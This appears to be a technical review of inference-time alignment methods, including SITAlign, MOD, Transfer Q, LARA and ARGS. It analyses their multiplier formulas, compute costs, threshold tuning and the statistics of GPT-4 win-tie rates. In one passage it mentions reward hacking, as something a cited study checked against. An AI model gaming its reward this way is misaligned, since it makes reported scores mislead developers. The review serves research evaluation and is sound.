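Their experiments included models trained from LLaMA2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. For every pair of these properties, MOD reached better trade-offs than averaging the models' parameters. With equal weights on all three, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Training a new model for each weighting gave better trade-offs between harmlessness and humour, but required much more computation. All these comparisons use reward models' scores, and Shi and colleagues warn that higher scores alone do not prove a method better, because of overoptimisation.

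MOD has to keep every model in memory and run each one for every token, and the models must share a vocabulary. Xie and colleagues also object that the results depend heavily on how good the separate models are. They instead merge the models' parameters into a single base model for each set of weights, then steer it with a merged value model, a network that predicts final scores from unfinished text.

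### How SITAlign chooses a token

In SITAlign, the method from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the user sets the threshold directly. At each step, it solves the constrained problem for the next token alone, using the scores that the finished reply can expect. It draws its candidates from a *baseline model*, which in the paper's experiments already favours helpfulness. The steps are:

1. Take ten candidate tokens from the baseline model.
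2. For each candidate, let a baseline model write the rest of the reply, and score the completed text for helpfulness and humour.
3. Use these scores to calculate a multiplier $\lambda$ for humour.
4. Multiply each candidate's probability by $\exp\big((\text{helpfulness} + \lambda \cdot \text{humour})/\beta\big)$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Draw a token from this distribution, add it to the text and start again.

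The second step is *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which solves the main problem with ARGS by having the reward models score only complete replies. When GPT-4 compared replies on 300 prompts, those from Transfer Q won or tied against those from ARGS between 68% and 87% of the time, depending on the models and data.

The estimates are noisy, however, because the algorithm by Chakraborty and colleagues generates only one continuation for each candidate token. If the scores of continuations have a standard deviation of 2, two equally good tokens will typically get estimates about two points apart. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential then makes one token about seven times as likely as the other, purely by chance.

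The estimates also depend on which model writes the continuation. If the baseline model rarely finishes a joke, a promising set-up will get a low humour score, even though a model steered towards humour might have finished it well. To correct for a baseline trained on a different score, Chakraborty and colleagues weight each continuation by its probability under a policy trained for the desired score, divided by its probability under the baseline. Without the correction, their method did worse in tests where the two scores differed. The appendix of *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes the same correction, but the paper's algorithm leaves it out.

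A threshold applied at every step can also be impossible to meet. If the estimated final humour is below the threshold for all ten candidates, no reweighting can raise the average to the threshold. This could easily happen at the start of a reply, before there is any sign of a joke, and near the end of a reply that has stayed serious.

### How much computation each method needs

The paper on SITAlign gives no running times, but the algorithm shows roughly how many tokens the method must generate. For a 200-token reply, the first step needs ten continuations of 199 tokens, the second needs ten of 198, and so on. The total is about 199,000 tokens, or nearly 1,000 for each token the user sees. Doubling the length of the reply roughly quadruples the total.

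| Method, for a 200-token reply and two properties | Tokens generated | Texts scored |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering 20 replies | 4,000 | 40 |
| ARGS, 10 candidates | 200 | 4,000 |
| MOD, two models | 200, each predicted by both models | 0 |
| SITAlign, 10 candidates | about 199,000 | 4,000 |

The token count for SITAlign assumes that one continuation per candidate provides both scores. If helpfulness and humour have separate baseline models, as the algorithm allows, the count doubles. A computer can generate the ten continuations in parallel, so the delay grows less than the token count. But for about the same number of tokens, a developer could sample 1,000 complete replies and filter them.

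### Checking SITAlign's multiplier

The third step of the algorithm needs a multiplier for every token. According to the paper, finding the exact multiplier iteratively would take too much computation, so it uses a quadratic approximation that gives an answer directly. The check below is not from the paper, but it uses the formula in the second preprint version of *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (31 May 2025), which the conference version may have corrected.

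Take a single constrained score and $\beta = 1$. Let $m$ be the candidates' mean humour under the baseline model and $q$ the mean of their squared humour scores. The exact dual function contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, $\log Z(\lambda)$. The paper approximates $Z$ by

$$Z(\lambda) \approx 1 + m\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2} q \lambda^2$$

but then minimises $Z(\lambda) - \lambda b$ instead of $\log Z(\lambda) - \lambda b$. The result is

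$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{b - m}{q}\right)$$

Keeping the logarithm gives a different quadratic:

$$\log Z(\lambda) \approx m\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}(q - m^2)\lambda^2$$

The denominator should therefore be $q - m^2$, the variance of the scores, rather than $q$, their second moment. The variance depends only on how far apart the scores are, while the second moment also depends on how far they are from zero, which is an arbitrary point on most reward models' scales.

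In the three-reply example with a threshold of 1.5, the paper's formula gives a multiplier of 0.3, while the exact multiplier is 1.83. Adding 10 to every humour score and to the threshold changes neither the problem nor the exact multiplier, but the formula then gives 0.004.

The error could be large on the scale that SITAlign uses for harmlessness, where the threshold is −12. Suppose the candidates' estimated scores average −14 with a standard deviation of 2. The second moment is 200 and the variance is 4, so the formula gives a multiplier of 0.01 instead of 0.5. Leaving helpfulness aside, a multiplier of 0.01 raises the average score by about 0.04 points, but it has to rise by 2 to reach the threshold.

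The approximation is also flawed because it models the dual function near the point where every weight is zero, including the weight on helpfulness, which the method fixes at 1. In the three-reply example, mean humour at that point is 1. This already meets a threshold of 1, so the formula returns a multiplier of 0. But the algorithm then rewards helpfulness, which lowers mean humour to 0.42.

The paper's general formula covers all the scores together. Applying it to helpfulness and humour, with no threshold for helpfulness, gives 0.13 instead of 0. The table compares these results with a corrected formula, which uses the variance and starts from the policy that already favours helpfulness. The second step applies the corrected formula again, starting from its first result.

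| How the multiplier is found, threshold 1 | Multiplier | Mean humour |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's formula, humour only | 0 | 0.42 |
| Paper's formula, both scores | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Corrected formula, one step | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| Corrected formula, two steps | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Exact solution | 1 | 1 |

An exact search would add very little to SITAlign's running time. Once the ten candidates have scores, testing a value of $\lambda$ takes only ten exponentials. In the experiments on Lagrangian reward augmentation, 10,000 binary searches, each using the scores of 40,000 replies, took about two minutes, or about 12 milliseconds per search. This is negligible compared with the time it takes to generate ten continuations. The quadratic formula has the advantage of always returning a finite number, whereas an exact search needs a cap on $\lambda$ for steps where no candidate can meet the threshold.

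These flaws may not show in SITAlign's results, because the paper justified its thresholds by the win-tie rate they produced. If the formula gives multipliers that are too small, a developer who tunes the threshold this way will end up with a higher one. In the three-reply example, getting the correct multiplier of 1 from the humour-only formula would take a threshold of 2.67, although no reply has a humour score above 2. Raising the threshold would still produce more humour, but its value would no longer be the level that humour reaches.

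So SITAlign may produce good replies even if its formula is wrong, and the code behind the experiments may differ from the printed formula. A simple test would be to compare the average constrained score of SITAlign's replies with the threshold.

### What SITAlign's theorems bound

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* proves two theorems about how close SITAlign comes to the ideal policy. The first assumes that the correct multiplier is known and bounds the loss from using an approximate policy. The second bounds the additional loss from using an approximate multiplier. Both theorems measure the loss in the Lagrangian, and neither bounds how far a reply's humour can fall below the threshold.

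The difference matters because a policy can lose humour and gain helpfulness, which changes the Lagrangian much less than either score. In the three-reply example with a threshold of 1, the policy that ignores humour has a Lagrangian of 0.73 at the correct multiplier, compared with 1 for the best policy. The gap is only 0.27, but its mean humour is 0.58 below the threshold.

The second theorem is also too loose to support the quadratic formula. Its proof replaces the error in the multiplier with $\Lambda$, the size of the largest multiplier considered, so a rule that always returned zero would satisfy the same bound. The proof also treats the largest threshold as a bound on the thresholds' size, which fails for negative thresholds such as −12. Shifting the scores to make them positive would avoid this, but it would also change the multiplier that SITAlign's formula gives.

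### One multiplier for all prompts

*Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculates the multiplier once, before any user writes a prompt. Like the method of Huang and colleagues, it scores replies sampled from the reference model and uses the scores to find $\lambda^*$ from the exact dual function. LARA does this by binary search. Any inference-time method can then use the combined score $r - \lambda^* c$, where $r$ is helpfulness and $c$ is the cost.

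The researchers used 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with 20 replies to each. Because future prompts may differ from these, they repeated the search for the multiplier on 10,000 random resamples of the data and chose a deliberately cautious value, the 97.5th percentile of the results. The multiplier was 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B with a harmfulness limit of −4, and 2.0 for Qwen-2.5-3B with a limit of 0.8. For the Llama model, a reply that scores one point higher on harmfulness therefore needs to score at least 0.6 points higher on helpfulness to be chosen.

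The two limits represent different degrees of safety. The researchers chose a strict limit for the Llama model because its average cost was already low, and a looser one for Qwen. They also trained their cost models without the safety labels that would give a cost of zero a fixed meaning.

LARA's threshold applies to the average over all prompts, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. SITAlign aims to meet its threshold on each prompt. LARA's calibration can also go out of date if users' prompts change, while SITAlign recalculates its multiplier for every token. But LARA's multiplier comes from the exact dual function, and using it adds almost no computation to the method it steers.

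### How the inference-time methods compare

LARA's experiments used the combined score in best-of-20 sampling and in three token-level methods, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q. They compared the results with those of two methods that change the model's weights, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the replies to 1,024 test prompts. The results for the Llama model were as follows.

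| Method | Changes the weights | Result by the reward and cost models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Best trade-off overall |
| Best-of-20 with LARA | No | Best trade-off without training; more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness |
| SafeDPO | Yes | Less helpful than best-of-20 with LARA |
| CD-Q | No | Most harmless of the token-level methods, but less helpful than the starting model |
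| ARGS and PARGS | No | More harmless than the starting model, but less helpful |

Without a penalty for harm, best-of-20 gave very harmful replies. Raising the multiplier from 0.6 to 2.0 lowered helpfulness but made the replies only slightly safer. GPT-4o-mini gave a broadly similar ranking, though its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with the multiplier.

The comparison shows that a good multiplier and 20 samples can match some forms of training, but it is a weaker test of token-level methods. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q all ran with a weight of 2 on the combined score, and Khanov and colleagues had already found that too high a weight makes replies worse. A lower weight might have preserved more helpfulness. The comparison also left out SITAlign, whose sampled continuations might work better than the scores for partial replies that ARGS relies on.

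Best-of-20 can also use more compute than training. It generates 20 replies for every one that a user sees, for as long as the model is in service, whereas Safe RLHF adds no computation after training. Sampling may use less compute for a model with few users or frequently changing thresholds, but training probably uses less for one that answers millions of prompts under the same threshold.

### Why best-of-N only approximates the theory

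The paper on LARA treats $\lambda^*$ as exact for methods that choose among complete replies, such as best-of-N, and as a heuristic for token-level methods. But the theory is exact for the optimal policy's distribution, which best-of-N does not follow. Best-of-N always picks the reply with the highest combined score in its sample, whereas the optimal policy gives a reply with a slightly higher score only slightly more often.

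In the three-reply example, the combined scores tie at a multiplier of 1. Raising the multiplier from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the best policy's mean humour from 0.93 to 1.07. With best-of-20, the same change raises it from almost 0 to almost 2, because the first reply wins nearly every time at 0.9 and the third at 1.1. Across thousands of prompts, these jumps happen at different multipliers, so the overall average changes more smoothly, but it can still differ from the theoretical value. A program could follow the theory more closely by choosing among the sampled replies at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{(r - \lambda^* c)/\beta}$.

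In practice, the approximation worked well for average cost. With the Llama model, best-of-20 met every limit that had a solution.

| Cost limit | Multiplier | Average cost of best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

Most of the averages are about 0.13 points below the limit. Interpolating between the rows suggests that a multiplier of about 0.4 would have met the limit of −4, so 0.6 is not quite the smallest multiplier that works, although the paper suggests it is. The cautious percentile probably explains part of the margin, and the difference between best-of-20 and the ideal policy may explain the rest.

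The researchers also advise making N at least as large as the number of replies per prompt used for calibration. With fewer samples, best-of-N cannot move as far from the reference model as assumed in calibration, so a multiplier calibrated on 20 replies would not suit best-of-5.

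## What the SITAlign experiments found

SITAlign's experiments matter more than its derivation, because the method could produce good replies even with a poor formula for the multiplier. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* tests SITAlign in three set-ups, each with its own dataset, open chat model and pair of properties.

| Dataset | Model | Primary score | Constrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
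| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

The main comparison method was MOD, which combines separately trained models with fixed weights. The researchers also ran simpler token-level steering in the style of ARGS. GPT-4 compared each method's reply with the unsteered baseline model's reply and scored both from 1 to 10 on one property. It did not compare SITAlign with MOD directly, so the headline results are differences between the two methods' win-tie rates against the baseline.

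### How the researchers set the constraint

The researchers chose SITAlign's thresholds, −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour, to give a 50% win-tie rate on the constrained property. At −12, GPT-4 therefore rated SITAlign's replies at least as harmless as the baseline's on half of the prompts and less harmless on the rest. The paper gives no threshold for faithfulness.

The paper justifies the 50% criterion by the close relation between reward scores and GPT-4's judgements. That relation helps to convert a win-tie rate into a score, but it would work equally well for a target of 40% or 80%, so it does not justify choosing 50% in particular.

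This procedure also makes success on the constraint automatic. The researchers looked for the threshold at which GPT-4 would report 50%, so we learn little from a result of 50%. We would learn more if they had chosen the threshold on one set of prompts and tested it on another, but the paper mentions no such split. It also doesn't report the average reward score of SITAlign's replies, which would show whether they reached −12.

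Using GPT-4 both to help set the threshold and to judge the replies weakens the helpfulness result less, because the researchers did not choose the threshold to maximise helpfulness. But if GPT-4 misses some kind of harm, it will miss it in both steps.

### The gains over MOD

On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's. In the humour set-up, the gain in helpfulness was about 10%. SITAlign also beat MOD on summary quality, though the text gives no number. *Steering Generative AI on the Fly*, a University of Maryland thesis that covers SITAlign, describes the gains as "up to 22.3%", so the gain on summaries was presumably no larger. MOD had higher win-tie rates on the constrained properties.

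It is unclear from the text whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases. If MOD's rate were 50%, a gain of 22.3 points would put SITAlign at 72.3%, while a relative gain of 22.3% would put it at about 61%. The abstract's phrase "by a margin of 22.3%" fits percentage points slightly better, but is not conclusive.

The paper illustrates the difference between the methods with an example in which a user asks what tools are needed to dismember a body. Steering for helpfulness alone produces a list of tools, and steering for harmlessness alone produces "I don't know. NO! NO! Why?" MOD politely refuses. SITAlign also refuses, but suggests that someone with a legal reason to dispose of human remains could consult a funeral director or medical examiner.

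SITAlign's answer seems more useful than MOD's and no more dangerous, but it is also more than three times as long. The baseline model's reply is a rambling account of murder cases that gives the Golden State Killer's age at his arrest as 21, when he was 72. If many of the baseline's replies were this poor, a high win-tie rate against them would be easy. But this is a single example that the researchers chose.

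### Raising the threshold

For the first two set-ups, the researchers also varied the threshold. A higher threshold slightly increased the win-tie rate on the constrained property and lowered it on helpfulness. At the highest thresholds, the rate on the constrained property levelled off. The researchers take this as evidence that reaching a suitable level is enough and that going beyond it only reduces helpfulness.

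The fall in helpfulness shows that the threshold has an effect in the expected direction. The levelling off has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not distinguish between a harmless reply and an even more cautious one, which would support the researchers' view. Another possible explanation is that SITAlign chooses among only ten tokens suggested by the baseline model. Once it nearly always picks the token with the best expected harmlessness, raising the threshold further has little effect.

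MOD's results could help distinguish between these explanations. If MOD's win-tie rate for harmlessness was higher than the level at which SITAlign's flattened out, then GPT-4 could still recognise safer replies, and SITAlign was failing to produce them. The paper doesn't discuss this comparison.

### Two points or two curves?

The researchers argue that MOD's extra harmlessness has little value once replies are harmless enough. In a summary for general readers, they describe SITAlign as pursuing one main goal while keeping the others "good enough". By that standard, the result favours SITAlign, because both methods met the 50% criterion, MOD comfortably, and SITAlign's replies were more helpful.

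The comparison with MOD doesn't show that SITAlign is the better method, because the paper reports MOD at only one weighting of helpfulness against the other property in each set-up, and doesn't give the weights. MOD exceeded the criterion, so putting less weight on the constrained property would probably have made it more helpful while still meeting the criterion.

The earlier three-reply example shows how large this effect can be. The replies score (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) for helpfulness and humour, and the reference model gives each with probability 1/3. Suppose MOD combines the probabilities of whole replies exactly, and a perfect judge compares its replies with the reference model's.

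| MOD's weight on humour | Win-tie rate, helpfulness | Win-tie rate, humour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 77% |

MOD with a weight of 0.08 just meets the 50% criterion for humour. On helpfulness, it beats MOD with a weight of 0.5 by about 17 percentage points and MOD with a weight of 0.75 by 27 points. The version with the higher weight does better on humour in both comparisons. The SITAlign paper reports the same pattern, but these comparisons are between versions of a single method.

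The invented numbers show that the reported pattern could appear even if the two methods offered the same trade-offs. They don't show that SITAlign's advantage comes entirely from the choice of MOD's weights. To find out whether SITAlign's trade-offs are better, the researchers could have tuned MOD's weight until it also had a 50% win-tie rate on the constrained property, then compared helpfulness. They tuned SITAlign in this way when they chose its thresholds.

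They could also have compared SITAlign with MOD using their threshold sweep, which shows SITAlign at several balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. One of these might match MOD's harmlessness, and if SITAlign were still more helpful there, the case for it would be much stronger. Li and colleagues mention other work that varies thresholds in this way to trace a Pareto front.

MOD's own evaluation was broader. Shi and colleagues tested eleven weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on the same summarisation dataset and the same two properties as SITAlign's third set-up. They also plotted trade-offs between helpfulness and humour on Anthropic-HH. They used LLaMA2-7B and scored the replies with reward models, so their numbers can't be compared with SITAlign's win-tie rates, but their results show that plotting a whole curve for MOD was practical.

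The researchers have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. A MOD user who wants a particular level of harmlessness has to search for the right weight, while SITAlign accepts a threshold directly. In these experiments, though, the researchers also had to search for the threshold, because they were aiming for a win-tie rate, not a score of −12.

### More than the threshold changed

Even with fairly chosen weights, comparing SITAlign with MOD would not isolate the benefit of the threshold, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, only SITAlign looks ahead by scoring full continuations. If its replies are better, the look-ahead may be the reason.

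A more direct test would keep SITAlign's continuations and scores but replace its changing multiplier with a fixed weight, tuned to give the same win-tie rate on the constrained property. Any remaining difference would come from how SITAlign sets its multiplier. In theory, that difference could be small or even negative, because a suitable fixed weight often does as well as a threshold on average.

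The comparison also omits filtering complete replies, a natural baseline because SITAlign's look-ahead needs so much computation. If filtering did equally well, there would be little reason to steer every token.

The paper also does not describe the separate models that MOD combined, although it names the baseline models in the table. A weak helpfulness model among them could therefore account for part of MOD's deficit.

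### How precise are the gains?

The paper doesn't report how many test prompts the win-tie rates are based on, and it includes no error bars or results from repeated runs. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose Transfer Q method SITAlign builds on, used 300 prompts in their GPT-4 comparisons. If SITAlign's evaluation used about as many and both win-tie rates were near 60%, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, or about 14 points with 100 prompts. These margins assume the two rates are independent. They would probably be somewhat smaller in practice because both methods answered the same prompts.

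A gain of 22.3 points would be well outside the margin of error with either 100 or 300 prompts. A gain of 10 points would be outside it with 300 prompts but not with 100. If the 10% is a relative gain on a rate of 60%, it is only 6 points and could be chance even with 300 prompts. The harmlessness result is therefore more secure than the humour result, unless the sample was very small.

The paper may also have swapped its length limits, which it gives as 128 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 for the reply. Many Reddit posts in the summarisation data are longer than 128 tokens, and GPT-4's instructions for judging summaries include not penalising a reply for being cut off. If replies did stop at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, some would have ended before the useful advice or the punchline.

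### What GPT-4 had to judge

No people rated the replies, so all three results depend on how GPT-4 interpreted the properties. The paper includes GPT-4's instructions only for summary quality and faithfulness, so readers can't see how the researchers defined helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. The two gains with published figures depend on those definitions.

The printed instructions for summary quality cover relevance, clarity, conciseness, accuracy and coherence. Accuracy here means reflecting the source without distortion, which is most of what faithfulness means. A method that invents facts should therefore lose marks on both the primary score and the constrained one, so the third set-up does not cleanly test raising one property while holding another above a threshold.

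The template for the judge also has places for the two summaries but none for the text they summarise. Without that text, GPT-4 could notice contradictions within a summary but could not check the summary against its source. The researchers may have supplied the text in some other way or shortened the template for print. If they didn't, the faithfulness results are very weak evidence of whether the summaries were faithful to their sources.

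### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. No later paper seems to have repeated its experiments or used SITAlign as a baseline. The Maryland thesis restates the 22.3% result and is not an independent test.

The closest later work, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026), addresses the same kind of constrained problem but cites neither SITAlign nor MOD, so it doesn't settle how the two rank against each other. Its evaluation includes two checks that SITAlign's lacks. It plots average helpfulness and average cost over a range of multipliers, which shows a trade-off curve instead of a single point, and it checks the average cost against the limit. The calibrated multiplier kept the average cost within the limit, and did so again on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

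## What a win-tie rate measures

A win-tie rate counts every tie as a full success, and most papers that use it do not report the number of ties. A model with a win-tie rate of 64% can therefore have won far more comparisons than it lost, or slightly fewer.

### How the protocol works

Khanov and colleagues used the protocol in 2024 to evaluate ARGS, their method of steering each token with a reward model. They picked 300 random prompts from the HH-RLHF test set and generated one reply to each with ARGS and one with an ordinary way of choosing tokens. They showed GPT-4 both replies together, in random order, and asked it to give each a single overall score from 1 to 10. The instructions listed helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but GPT-4 was not asked to score these separately. ARGS got credit for a prompt if its reply scored higher or tied.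 They took this scoring method from the team behind Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023.

ARGS had a win-tie rate of 64.33% against greedy decoding and 54.33% against top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the k most likely ones. The paper does not report wins and ties separately.

Papers still follow this protocol in 2026. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, transform the reward before a method such as ARGS uses it. They calculate a cut-off for each prompt, then push rewards above it towards a maximum and the rest towards zero. They compared this with the unchanged reward and two simpler rescalings on 300 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The 18 win-tie rates ranged from 59.3% to 76.0%, with averages of 66.8%, 69.6% and 66.7% against the three alternatives. Wang and colleagues take these rates as evidence that their higher rewards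 do not come from reward hacking. They do not report the ties either.

### The arithmetic of ties

Let $w$, $t$ and $l$ be the shares of prompts on which a method wins, ties and loses. They add up to 1, so

$$\text{win-tie rate} = w + t = 1 - l$$

The win-tie rate is therefore the loss rate subtracted from 1. It reveals how often the method lost but not how often it won.

If two systems are equally good, each wins as often as it loses, and both have a win-tie rate of $(1+t)/2$, where $t$ is the fraction of prompts that end in a tie. With ties on 30% of prompts, each system wins 35% and loses 35%, so each has a win-tie rate of 65% against the other. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same identity in a proof, written as wins plus half the ties equal one half.

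The break-even point is thus 50% only when there are no ties. A method with a win-tie rate of $W$ wins more often than it loses only if the share of ties is below $2W - 1$. For ARGS, the limits are as follows. (Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens that together have a given probability, and contrastive search avoids tokens that repeat what the text already contains.)

| ARGS compared with | Win-tie rate | Loss rate | Share of ties at which wins equal losses |
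|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 64.33% | 35.67% | 28.7% |
| Contrastive search | 62.00% | 38.00% | 24.0% |
| Nucleus sampling | 55.33% | 44.67% | 10.7% |
| Top-k sampling | 54.33% | 45.67% | 8.7% |

Against top-k sampling, ARGS won or tied on 163 prompts and lost on 137. If 26 of the 163 were ties, it won as often as it lost. If 40 were ties, it won only 123 times, but the win-tie rate would still be 54.33%.

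A method with a win-tie rate of 50% loses on half of the prompts and wins or ties on the other half, so if there are any ties, it loses more often than it wins. SITAlign's replies can therefore meet its 50% target for the constrained property while doing worse than the baseline's more often than they do better.

A method can lose more comparisons than it wins and still have a respectable win-tie rate. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, tried to make models more helpful on sensitive prompts. One of their comparison methods told the model to assume that the user meant no harm. With Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 939 such prompts, the judge found the replies more helpful than the original ones in 30.2% of cases and less helpful in 37.0%. Counting ties as well as wins gives a win-tie rate of 63.0%, almost as high as the 64.33% for ARGS against greedy decoding. Manoranjan and colleagues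 report wins and losses separately, so readers can see that the instruction made replies less helpful more often than it improved them.

### How the format creates ties

The number of ties depends on how close the replies are and on how the judge has to answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of replies in two ways. The replies tied in 59.8% of pairs when GPT-5 scored each one separately from 0 to 100, but in only 3.9% when it saw both and chose A, B or a tie.

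Two equally good systems would have win-tie rates of about 80% under the separate scoring and 52% under the direct comparison. A paper could therefore report a rate about 28 points higher by switching from direct comparison to separate scoring, even if the replies stayed the same.

GPT-5 produced so many ties on a scale of 101 numbers because it used only about 20 of them. Most of these ties did not mean that the replies were equally good. In 3,662 of the pairs that tied on separate scores, the reference scores favoured one reply. The direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of those pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

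*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between well-calibrated ties and lost resolution, and that distinction fits this result. A judge's tie is well calibrated if people also see no clear winner. If people agree that one reply is better, the tie is a loss of resolution, because the judge has missed or discarded a real difference. A win-tie rate counts both kinds of tie equally in a method's favour, so a judge that cannot tell replies apart gives every method a high rate.

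The ARGS format falls between Landesberg's two. GPT-4 sees both replies at once, which should help it to separate them, but a scale from 1 to 10 allows few distinct scores if the judge keeps to whole numbers. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) is the best available guide to the format's tie rate. Its printed instructions closely follow those for ARGS, though it also describes the judge as choosing the more helpful reply or declaring a tie. Lin and Zhang used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 150 HH-RLHF prompts. In four comparisons with an eight-billion-parameter model, 10% to 14% of the results were ties.

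At those rates, ARGS would still have beaten greedy decoding. With 12% ties, it would have won on 52% of prompts and lost on 36%. But it would have lost to top-k sampling, with 42% wins and 46% losses, and come out almost level with nucleus sampling. These figures are rough because the judge and the models were different. All 18 comparisons by Wang and colleagues would still show more wins than losses, because even at their lowest win-tie rate, 59.3%, ties would have to reach nearly 19% for losses to equal wins. Their claim of an improvement is therefore fairly safe, but its size is uncertain. With 12% ties, their average win-tie rate of 66.8% would mean 55% wins and 33% losses.

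Small changes to the judge's prompt can remove ties. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) uses a similar two-score prompt, but lets the judge score in steps of 0.25 and forbids it to give both replies the same score. If the judge follows this instruction, evenly matched models each score 50%, and the result is not comparable with a win-tie rate from the ARGS prompt. However, a judge that finds no difference between the replies must then choose on some other basis, such as which reply came first.

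Direct comparison doesn't always make ties rare either. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared how well two passages answered a search query. They declared ties in about 24% to over 45% of cases, and more often when the passages were closer in quality. When they chose a passage, even the weakest model was right more than 85% of the time, so they erred mainly by missing differences. Landesberg's 3.9% therefore applies to one judge and one task, and researchers have to count the ties in their own comparisons.

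Technical failures can also be recorded as ties. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, queries the judge again if its answer is unreadable, and records a tie if the second answer is unreadable too. This is harmless in *LaoBench* because each model gets half a point for a tie, but under a win-tie rule the method under test would get a full success for every reply the judge failed to assess.

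### People call ties more often than GPT-4

Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, trained Llama 2 to avoid logical fallacies with several methods, including an existing one, CPO, and their own, FIPO. People and GPT-4 then compared short arguments from each trained model with those from the model before this training, and could call a tie.

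| Method | Judge | Win | Tie | Loss | Win-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPO | People | 46% | 31% | 23% | 77% |
| FIPO | GPT-4 | 63.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 67% |
| CPO | People | 50.3% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| CPO | GPT-4 | 52.5% | 4% | 43.5% | 56.5% |

People called ties about nine times as often as GPT-4 for FIPO and more than twice as often for CPO. Mouchel and colleagues suggest that people choose a tie when two brief arguments both address the topic adequately, because it is hard to say which is better. The human figures exclude pairs on which the three annotators reached no majority, so the share of ties might differ if every pair were counted.

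The results for FIPO also show how a win-tie rate can reverse a comparison between judges. FIPO's wins exceeded its losses by 23 points with human judges (46% against 23%) and by 30.5 points with GPT-4, yet its win-tie rate was ten points higher with the human judges. Someone who saw only the win-tie rates would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 rated FIPO less favourably than people did.

Win rates alone would also mislead. People gave CPO more wins than FIPO but also far more losses, so CPO led the original model by only 10 points. Readers need two of the three shares (wins, ties and losses) to see that FIPO did better.

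Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies from two models, suggest that ties are most common between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs in which neither model had much of a lead. At that rate, two equal models would each have a win-tie rate of about 61%. Ties therefore inflate the win-tie rate most when methods are nearly equal, which is also when readers most need it to tell the methods apart.

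### How much chance adds

Another 300 prompts would have produced a somewhat different win-tie rate. For a rate $W$ measured on $n$ prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

For ARGS against greedy decoding, this gives a margin of 5.4 points either way, or a range of about 59% to 70%. For ARGS against top-k sampling, the range is about 49% to 60%, so the result would be inconclusive even with no ties. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

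These ranges still describe the win-tie rate, when the question is whether the method wins more often than it loses. For that, the quantity to test is $w - l$, with a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w-l)^2}{n}}$$

With 12% ties, ARGS would lead greedy decoding by 16.7 ± 10.4 points, which is a clear lead. With 20% ties, the lead would be 8.7 ± 10.1 points, which could be chance. The lead stops being clear at about 18% ties. The paper doesn't report the share of ties, so we can't tell whether ARGS's lead could be chance, even though its win-tie rate is well above 50%.

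The margins reflect only the variation from the choice of prompts. Top-k sampling would produce different replies on another run, and the judge might score the same replies differently. A single pass over 300 prompts does not measure either kind of variation.

### Comparing two methods through a third

Researchers often compare two methods by measuring each one's win-tie rate against the same baseline. The difference between the two rates is the difference between their loss rates. For instance, if SITAlign's 22.3% gain in helpfulness over MOD is in percentage points, SITAlign lost to the baseline on 22.3 fewer prompts out of every 100 than MOD did. It might have tied more often without winning more often.

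Even when ties are counted correctly, a win rate against a baseline ignores how large each win is. Suppose the baseline scores 5 on each of ten prompts. Method A scores 6 on seven of them and 4 on the other three. Method B scores 9 on six and 4 on the other four. Method A beats the baseline 70% of the time and method B 60%, with no ties. But if a judge compared A and B directly, B would win on the six prompts where it scores 9, which is 60% of the total.

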